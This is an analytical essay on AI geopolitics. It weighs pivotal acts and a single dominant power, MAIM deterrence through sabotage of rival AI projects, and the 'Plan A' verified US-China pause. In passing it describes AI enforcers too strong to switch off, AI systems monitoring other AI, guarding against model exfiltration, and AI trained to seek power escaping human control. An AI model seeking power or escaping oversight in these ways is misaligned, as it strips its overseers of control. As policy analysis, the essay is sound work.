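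The coalition would therefore offer every country a deal. Countries that accepted AI monitoring and gave up their most dangerous weapons would keep their sovereignty, and nuclear powers might also receive a larger share of the new wealth. If a country refused, the coalition would have to disable its weapons, perhaps with bee-sized drones that cut the wires inside them. A power that won a war could impose similar terms. The AI Futures Project's two stories of an all-out race both end in war between the United States and China, and Matolcsi says the group gives a 40% chance that one of the two stories happens.

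For this peace to be stable, the AI systems enforcing it would need to be too strong for any member to switch off. Their orders would be to prevent invasions and stop anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, perhaps until all the major powers agreed to release them from these orders. Matolcsi admits that this requires a lot of trust, but he thinks many AI systems of roughly human ability could manage such a narrow task, even if they were only about as thoughtful and well-meaning as an average AI researcher today. Designing a superintelligence that would design its own successors would require much more wisdom, and people would have no way to check the result.

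Once nobody can race, Matolcsi would stop short of superintelligence, because the main excuse for rushing to it would be gone. A far more intelligent system might think in concepts that no human understands, and be so persuasive that people could no longer get impartial advice from it. He would rather let several generations grow up in a safer and richer world and decide for themselves how to go further. To prevent permanent stagnation, he suggests setting deadlines in advance, such as another step in AI after 100 years and a first interstellar ship after 200, unless 80% of people vote against it.

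Matolcsi does not want anyone to seek dominance for its own sake, and he finds the prospect alarming. He would prefer countries to agree to pause AI now, then gradually become friendlier until war between great powers was as unthinkable as war between France and Germany is today. He counts this as another route to unipolarity, but France and Germany still have separate armies and neither can command the other. His preferred outcome would therefore be a peaceful plural world by the definition used here.

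His prediction is also more about the outcome of rivalry than its timing. An arrangement with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has about an even chance of lasting 69 years, which might be long enough for a short reflection.

### Whether history tends towards one power

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction in 1951. He forecast that, "unless something quite unforeseen occurs", the century would end with human extinction, a collapse in population or a single world government. None of these happened. In the discussion of his essay, Matolcsi defended the forecast as "not that bad". He guessed that Russell had been about 90% confident, and put the true chance of nuclear war or world government by 2000 at about 50%, or 1.4% a year.

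Matolcsi argued that the atomic war Russell expected did not happen because technology advanced much more slowly than Russell had thought it would. In 2000, hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody had built a reliable defence against long-range missiles. AI could restart the rapid progress that Russell feared. A critic replied that people usually date technological stagnation from the 1970s, and that Russell had expected war as soon as the Soviet Union had enough bombs, even without new inventions. The critic argued that peace lasted because nuclear weapons were inherently difficult to defend against and the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences. Matolcsi accepted that Russell had been "pretty wrong", and added that politicians had gradually learned that nobody could win a nuclear war.

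If Russell gave his forecast a 90% chance, he gave only a 10% chance to what happened. Someone who shared Matolcsi's 50% estimate would have given it five times that chance. The record therefore counts strongly against Russell's confidence, but only weakly against the milder claim that rivalry was dangerous and the world was lucky. Both explanations depend on the lack of a good defence against retaliation. If AI provided such a defence, the years since 1951 would be a poor guide to the future.

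Matolcsi also points to Germany. When the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states. The same territory now has about seven, almost all of which belong to the European Union and NATO. This is evidence that small states tend to merge, but the worldwide trend has been less simple. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. The United States came close to Matolcsi's idea of unipolarity in the 1990s, but it could not have safely disarmed China or Russia, and its lead has since shrunk. States have consolidated in some periods, but no single power has dominated the world and stayed dominant.

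Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests that unipolarity may seem natural because central solutions are easier to imagine. One ruler with one plan is easy to picture, whereas a stable balance among many actors depends on countless habits and institutions that nobody designed. This weakens Matolcsi's argument, which relies on the difficulty of picturing such a balance, though it does not show that the balance would survive advanced AI.

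### What preparing for dominance does to everyone else

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company that intended to shut down its competitors by force would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once the company had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could interfere. Rivals would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs and, fearing for their own safety, would race harder and less cautiously.

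Critch also disputes that the first company to build AGI would have to stop the others itself. He agrees that if the world lets AGI projects continue unchecked, one of them will probably cause a disaster. But long before it had AGI, the company could demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders and help them write regulations. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but he objects to AI companies planning to build and use them.

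Readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts understand this option but expect it to fail. Saying that the United Nations should deal with the problem does not help someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care. Critch answered in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that the world could change direction through many acts by many people and institutions, which would be harder to coordinate but less reckless. According to one reader's summary of the debate that followed, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would also require politically unacceptable steps.

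Another critic, commenting on *Pivotal acts means something specific*, thinks the idea of a pivotal act encourages people to look for heroic deeds, when complex systems usually become safer through many smaller changes. Yudkowsky could answer that small changes are too slow if the next AGI project is only six months behind the first. The disagreement depends largely on how much time passes between the first clear warning and the first system capable of destroying the world.

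Neutral outsiders may have become harder to find since 2022. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this may see a company's alarming demonstration as a reason to take over the project and speed it up.

### Provoking the war

A government that bids for dominance gives its rivals a reason to attack before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman base this objection on the racers' own assumptions. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it arrived suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrents. Rivals who also expected this would see the project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. In one war game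 that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

They consider three ways the leader might escape this danger, and argue that each undermines the case for racing. If its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, the leader would have no need to race them. A secret project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. If rivals held back because they thought they could still win, the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time for safety. Rivals could also keep up by spying, which might prevent a war but would waste the effort of racing.

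Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint in return. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1. By their description, a state that races alone should get 2 and its rival 0, although their printed table reverses these figures. With the payoffs as described, a state does better by holding back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race.

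The trust dilemma exists only if leaders believe that the winner of the race would also face grave danger. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cared only about its own survival would then build superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a bid for dominance would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and sabotage might not work. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also say China does not yet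 appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American bid for dominance could therefore prompt it to start racing.

### Whether the winner would deliberate

Early action is supposed to make room for reflection, but the winner might never allow it. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system strong enough to overpower foreign armies would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over their own country. A company, a project leader or a few security officials could then stage a coup much more easily. Racing would make this more likely, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without the public debate needed to decide who should control it. Even a government that began with good intentions could come to care more about keeping power than about its original goals.

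Matolcsi's deadlines and MacAskill and Hadshar's expiry date are meant to prevent this, but both would depend on the winner keeping a promise that nobody outside could enforce. A coalition is better placed than a single government because its members could hold one another to the agreement, provided each kept enough independent power to deter the others from breaking it. But such a coalition would keep some of the rivalry that early action was supposed to end.

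An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could hold together, because states and minds stay united mainly when they face outside resistance. Without an enemy, it argues, a world power's armies, agencies and industries would compete with one another and eventually fight, and its original values would not survive. As evidence, the essay cites the failure of Yudkowsky's research institute to find a mathematical design for an AI that would reliably keep its goals. That failure does not show that such a design is impossible, and a temporary guardian does not need to last forever. Even if the essay is right, a dominant power might hold together for a century, but its breakup could return the world to armed rivalry with far more dangerous weapons.

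### How long a wait is too long

A simple comparison shows what supporters of early action need to believe. Suppose that acting early yields, on average, a fraction *a* of the value of a well-deliberated future. This average includes the chance that the attempt ends in disaster. If a plural world must survive *T* years to complete its deliberation, at an annual risk of *h*, then early action is better only when

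*a* > (1 − *h*)^*T*.

Acting early and waiting *T* years to deliberate are equally good when *T* = ln *a* / ln(1 − *h*), where *a* is the share of the possible value that early action would achieve and *h* is the annual risk of losing that value while waiting. If early action would achieve half the possible value, the break-even wait is about 34 years at a 2% annual risk and 138 years at 0.5%.

| Value of acting early (*a*) | Break-even wait at 2% a year | At 0.5% a year | At 0.1% a year |
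|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 years | 21 years | 105 years |
| 0.5 | 34 years | 138 years | 693 years |
| 0.1 | 114 years | 459 years | 2,301 years |

High values of *a* are difficult to justify. If an attempt had a 60% chance of success and the winner then achieved 80% of what good deliberation could, *a* would be 0.48. The odds guessed in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* would put *a* at 0.25 or less. If the essay's one-in-four risk for multipolar attempts came before the yearly risk began, the break-even wait would be at least 54 years at a yearly risk of 2% and 219 years at 0.5%. Matolcsi's plan would lower *a* further, because a 100-year pause under a single power would carry its own yearly risk. Even a risk of 0.1% a year would reduce *a* by about a tenth.

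The comparison can also favor waiting too much, because it assumes that a plural world that survived would deliberate perfectly. If it would reach only 70% of the possible value, then at *a* = 0.5 the break-even wait falls to 17 years with an annual risk of 2% and 67 years with a risk of 0.5%. But if deliberation were perfect and the risk began at 1% a year and halved every decade, early action would be better only if *a* exceeded about 0.82, however long the deliberation took.

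The formula also leaves out the possibility of acting later. Suppose that deliberation takes 100 years and the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Waiting the full 100 years is worth about 0.52 on average, slightly more than acting at once with *a* = 0.5. But if a power learned the true risk after ten years, it could keep waiting in the safer case and act in the more dangerous one, which would be worth about 0.66 on average.

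The value of deliberating for ten years depends on still being able to act afterward. If a leading power had a 5% chance each year of losing its advantage, it would have about a 60% chance of keeping it for a decade. The risk of losing the lead is the strongest reason to act before the evidence is clear, but it applies only if someone has a decisive lead.

The annual risk also depends partly on what the powers do while they wait. If one of them prepares to seize control in case the world becomes too dangerous, the others have more reason to strike first. If those preparations raised the risk from 0.5% to 2% a year, the break-even wait at *a* = 0.5 would fall from 138 years to 34. Early action would then look justified partly because a power had prepared for it.

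## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

An early bid for power is dangerous because rivals fear being dominated, but that same fear might stop anyone from making one. If every government expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, none would have much reason to start. Supporters of this idea model it loosely on nuclear deterrence.

A nuclear first strike makes sense only if it leaves the victim unable to hit back. Once both superpowers had a second-strike capability, even a flawless surprise attack would have led to the attacker's destruction. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list other conditions that nuclear deterrence depends on. A nuclear launch is unmistakable. The victim can see the missiles coming, knows who sent them, and can be confident that enough of its own missiles will survive and get through. The weapons do not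 launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes an AI counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival closing in on superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project, and the rival, expecting this, would hold back. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

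*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, explains why a state would take such a risk. Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to see a superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. An American promise to use such power peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They consider an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated recursive self-improvement, the greatest danger because it could make a small lead grow very quickly. The developer might also lose control of its systems, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

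States also have the means to interfere with a rival's AI development. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Sabotage would begin with spying and covert operations to spoil training runs. If these failed, a state could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and eventually threats against targets unrelated to AI. At each step of this "escalation ladder", the racing state would have a chance to back down.

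Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states will make such threats whether or not anyone plans for them, but that the resulting standoff needs careful maintenance. In their view, each government should make clear which projects it would attack and how it would escalate. Governments should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They should also let rivals learn enough to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs consumer services.

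Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state that sabotages first does not need forces that can survive an attack, and the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody could tell who was responsible.

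MAIM needs data centres to remain open to attack, but the nuclear analogy can also support deterring such attacks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

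### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

A government can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance only if it detects the bid. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this will be harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much easier to hide. In January 2025, American officials and AI developers said they were surprised by R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek built with far less money and equipment than its American rivals used. Frontier research is also spread over many laboratories and worksites, and a state that feared sabotage would try to mislead foreign spies about its progress. Spying could also raise tensions, because a spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the method.

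A state could cause a disaster by missing a real bid, or by attacking a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary national cloud service. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a secret bid in any given year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%, and the chance of at least one missed bid would be about 10%. If every missed bid and one in ten false alarms ended in catastrophe, the annual risk would be almost 1%. Agencies could miss fewer bids by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then raise more false alarms.

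Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that frightened governments would be more likely to overreact without an agreed ladder of responses. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals plenty of time to respond. This answers the worry about speed better than the worry about secrecy, because a rival can use that time only if it knows the recursion has begun.

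In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney points out that MAIM depends on a moderate pace of progress. China might not notice in time if AI improved too fast, but if it improved too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive lead and China would have no need to attack. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence could therefore follow American progress accurately while the government misjudged what it meant.

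### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the "red line", the point at which the threatened response begins. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to monitor the line, and everyone must understand where it is.

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that a rival who waited until then to act would have almost no margin for error. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers, and each new model is likely to take over a little more of it. A government also could not easily ban only the dangerous abilities, because a model that is better at programming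 will probably be better at AI research too.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, deterrence often works without an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Mild sabotage early on could also show a rival which activities are unacceptable.

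These examples involve distinct events, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. But the automation of research is gradual, and a state that has tolerated ten small steps will find it hard to convince anyone that it would fight over the eleventh. Ambiguity might make a cautious rival stop early, but a bolder one could keep testing how far it can go.

Inspections would make the red line easier to monitor, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead demand inspections by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rivals would have good reason to resist such blackmail. MIRI would prefer a much earlier red line, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres.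 Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but a line this early would delay many of the benefits of AI.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

A successful attack might only slow a project down. MIRI points out that developers can return to an earlier version of a model if someone corrupts its training. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different organisations, so an attacker would struggle to damage most of them before someone noticed and turned off the power. In exercises that simulate a race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that the sample of exercises is small.

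A delay could still prevent dominance, which depends more on the gap between rivals than on how advanced either is. A defender of MAIM made this point in reply to Wildeford and Delaney, who put China only about six months behind the United States. Sabotage that delayed the American project by six months would erase that lead. But if both sides lost six months, the gap would remain. Each would also have to keep sabotaging the other for as long as the rivalry lasted, which would mean a permanent low-level conflict between nuclear powers.

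Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, raise a different problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. The threat then gives it little reason to stop. A variation on the earlier example of two powers makes the objection more precise. Two rivals again share a prize worth 1, and one of them considers racing for all of it. Let *d* be the chance that sabotage stops the race. A failed race leaves the racer with its original half, minus a cost *c* for wasted investment, reprisals and any wider conflict. If sabotage fails, the racer wins everything, unless it loses control of its own AI and is left with nothing, which has probability *r*. Racing beats restraint when

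(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) + *d*(0.5 − *c*) > 0.5.

The table gives the chance of stopping the race that sabotage must exceed to deter it.

| Cost of a failed race (*c*) | No risk of losing control | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 17% |

If a state loses nothing by failing, even near-certain sabotage will not deter it from racing, which is the extreme case of the RAND objection. A threat of wider punishment makes failure worse, so sabotage can deter even when it is unreliable. But MIRI warns that threats of punishment are usually less stable than threats to block a project, and more likely to escalate. Fear of losing control of AI also makes deterrence easier, without any added threat. If the risk of losing control is above 50%, racing would not be worthwhile even if nobody interfered.

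The example assumes that the racer expects its rival to hold back. If the racer suspects that its rival has a secret project, its half of the prize is less secure and racing becomes more attractive. Deterrence therefore has to both threaten each state and reassure it about its rival's intentions.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals reserve their most severe threats for the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money and effort protecting its data centres, which would slow its research.

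### Hardened data centres and the temptation to hurry

Limited sabotage may not remain possible for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect the most important AI projects to become much better protected, partly because their own AI systems could find and repair software flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop a rival's project. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced model there, and the conflict could become nuclear.

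Fear of retaliation might also stop a state from attacking at all. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could further discourage an attack by hiding its progress, hardening its data centres and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

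Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening would take a lot of effort and time, which rivals could use to catch up. A state that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, giving others grounds for stronger action. Rivals could threaten to attack an underground data centre while it was still being built. That threat is harder to make against a project spread across many ordinary-looking sites.

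Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. But weaker security would also help criminals and smaller states steal the models, which conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

Arnold worries that the threat of sabotage could lead each side to attack first because it expects the other to do so. This spiral would probably be weaker than its nuclear equivalent. A nuclear first strike might disarm the enemy, but bombing a rival's data centres does not protect a state's own. If both sides lost their most advanced projects, neither would dominate, which is roughly MAIM's aim. This holds only if the conflict stays limited, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia,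 might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' projects.

Haste may be the more serious problem. Suppose a state's rivals have a 10% chance each month of finding and stopping its secret project. A 12-month project would have a 28% chance of escaping them, and a six-month project would have a 53% chance. A team could therefore nearly double its chance of finishing by cutting six months of safety testing from the longer project, so the threat of sabotage could make the projects that still go ahead more dangerous.

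### How long MAIM could last

Even MAIM's defenders do not expect it to hold for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will prevent destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify more reliably.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the threat would weaken over time because sabotage can destroy machines but does not stop people elsewhere from inventing better chips and algorithms. If the number of chips needed to build a given system halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 100 in ten years. If it halved every two years, this would take twenty years. They acknowledge that the most advanced systems might still need large, visible data centres. But an arrangement that has to prevent superintelligence for fifty years must also prevent the small projects that become possible near the end.

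A long period of deterrence could change the kind of AI that states build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that each state would want systems that strongly favour it, police its rivals and push back against them by any means short of escalation. Designers would then have a reason to make AI seek power, and humans could later lose control of it. But states would train AI to serve their own interests even without deterrence, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to this danger. A long period of deterrence would also give researchers more time to make AI safe and societies more time to prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence would raise or lower the total risk from misaligned AI, or whether it would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than an open race.

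Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work even briefly. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States presses on, which could start a major war. These are one analyst's guesses, and they cover only whether MAIM would work at first. Delaney thinks whether it lasted for years or decades would depend on verification, because a state that could not check its rivals would be under pressure to break out first.

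Governments would also have to accept the logic of MAIM before it could restrain them. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments generally see AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, which gives little sign that it accepts a duty to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that attitudes will change once security officials understand what is at stake. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence against a bid for total power.

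Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, who wrote the RAND critique with Rehman, have also looked for stability without such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient so that the United States could deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. This strategy also draws on the Cold War, but its emphasis on resilience is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed.

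MAIM might be most useful as a source of bargaining power. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues suggesting that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. Mutual vulnerability in AI could likewise give rivals a reason to accept inspections they would refuse today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could allow time for such cooperation, but warn that it could also make rivals too hostile to cooperate.

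## The case for a verified agreement between the United States and China

Threats of sabotage would matter less if each government could verify that its rival was holding back. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China verify each other's restraint and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group assumed American leaders would choose wisely, but had every other government follow its own interests and cheat when it would benefit from doing so.

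### How Plan A would work

In the story, after a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s, the American government decides that it is losing control of events. It does not want to slow down alone and let China take the lead, so it proposes joint regulation. Alexander thinks China could plausibly accept, because it has similar worries about AI and, since it is losing the race, would be better off with an enforced tie.

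The two governments do not trust each other, so the agreement has to protect each of them even if the other cheats as much as it can. It starts with the supply of advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Both governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors. Most existing chips sit in data centres so large that their electricity use reveals them, and investigators could trace most of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

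Owners would then have to move their chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter. Functions built into the chips could record what they compute, taps on network cables could copy the data passing between them, and sensors could measure their power use. Staff could also report violations, so anyone cheating would have to get past all of these checks. Alexander writes that the technology would take a year or two to get ready. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with AI Futures Project head Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the first equipment would cost several billion dollars. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

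Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to publish how they build and train their models, but keep conversations with customers private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous methods or hidden biases, and safety researchers could learn from one another. Publication would also help slower companies and countries catch up. He considers this an advantage because he does not want a few company heads or a single president to control all the most capable systems.

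Under the agreement, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace from the early 2030s. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI had reached about the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AI systems would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. Meanwhile, people would debate which values to give more powerful AI, and whether it should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on its own. If nobody had solved alignment by the planned end of the pause, the pause could be extended.

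Even during the pause, the economy would roughly double every year, which could upset the balance of power by itself. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. Under the plan, countries would therefore cap their growth at one doubling a year and confine the fastest AI-run industry to zones that all parties can monitor.

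Around 2040, once researchers were very sure that AI was aligned, governments following Plan A would give it final control over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. Elected and party leaders would still make everyday policy. Alexander says the AI systems could then take until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe, because waiting would be much less risky. Rival human governments would therefore have to keep the peace for only ten or fifteen years, and the plan relies on AI to keep it during any longer period of reflection.

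### Why its authors would not wait longer

Alexander says this timetable is short partly because arms-control treaties often lapse when relations sour. If the parties let fifty years pass without using the time, he thinks the agreement would probably collapse and leave the world where it started.

Another reason is that China could probably hide too few chips to advance AI quickly. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, quotes the group's estimate of how much AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the agreement. The 80% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, so the 1.5% in Alexander's account is close to a worst case. The median equals about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert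 project would need more than a decade to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI very rapidly and repeatedly improves itself.

This estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given task every year, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could do after six years what had once taken all of them. If the requirement halved every two years, the same project would need twelve years. The covert project therefore stays more than a decade away only if the agreement both controls chips and slows research into algorithms.

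The same progress would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment found in an ordinary university laboratory. Inspectors could not find every such machine without very intrusive surveillance. Alexander also worries about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help prevent. As alignment research made AI safer, these dangers would eventually outweigh the remaining risk from AI. He thinks this would happen after decades of delay, but well before the delay reached centuries.

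One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that even a decade is available. He expects researchers to discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, and counting large data centres would not prevent this. He proposes letting only vetted researchers see advanced work, and having the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then have any dangerous algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The first reader conceded that this would still be very bad, and said he mainly wanted to delay the discovery.

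Plan A replies that it already does a good deal to slow algorithmic progress, and that stricter limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan adds that researchers have rarely found sudden breakthroughs that work with little computing power. That is some reassurance for the next few years, but less for a period in which billions of expert-level AI systems would be doing research, even if the rules directed most of them towards safety.

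### Computing power as dry tinder

Plan A lets the supply of legal chips grow so that hidden projects stay comparatively small. If legal computing power grew a hundredfold, a hidden stock equal to 1.5% of the original total would be about 0.015% of the new one. But if the agreement failed, all those legal chips would be available for a race.

Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He imagines a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then fills its streets with wooden towers for studying fire. By his reading of the AI Futures Project's figures, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster (5²) than in 2030 if the agreement broke down in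 2033, and about 600 times faster (5⁴, or 625) if it broke down in 2040.

The arithmetic is right, but the 2040 figure depends heavily on its inputs. The group gives a range for how quickly computing power would grow after 2033, and the ends of that range imply a speed-up of about 240 to 1,600 times. Davidson also uses the whole world's computing power, while a country that broke the agreement would have only its own share. By the figures he quotes, the United States would hold 35% of the total in 2040, down from 80% before the agreement. An American project would then run about 350 times faster than it would have before, and would still finish a year's progress in roughly a day.

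The fivefold estimate matters more. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last if it would have taken a year in 2030.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in computing power | After a breakdown in 2033 | After a breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |

Rivals would have about three weeks to respond in 2040 with the lowest speed-up and less than a day with the highest. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so choosing between these rows depends on models of AI research. Experiments might take a minimum time to run no matter how many chips a project had, which would make the shortest times unrealistic.

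Forbidden algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use, so a government that left the agreement could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also become able to start an intelligence explosion during the 2030s. Each would then have more reason to fear that another was about to start one, and so to start first.

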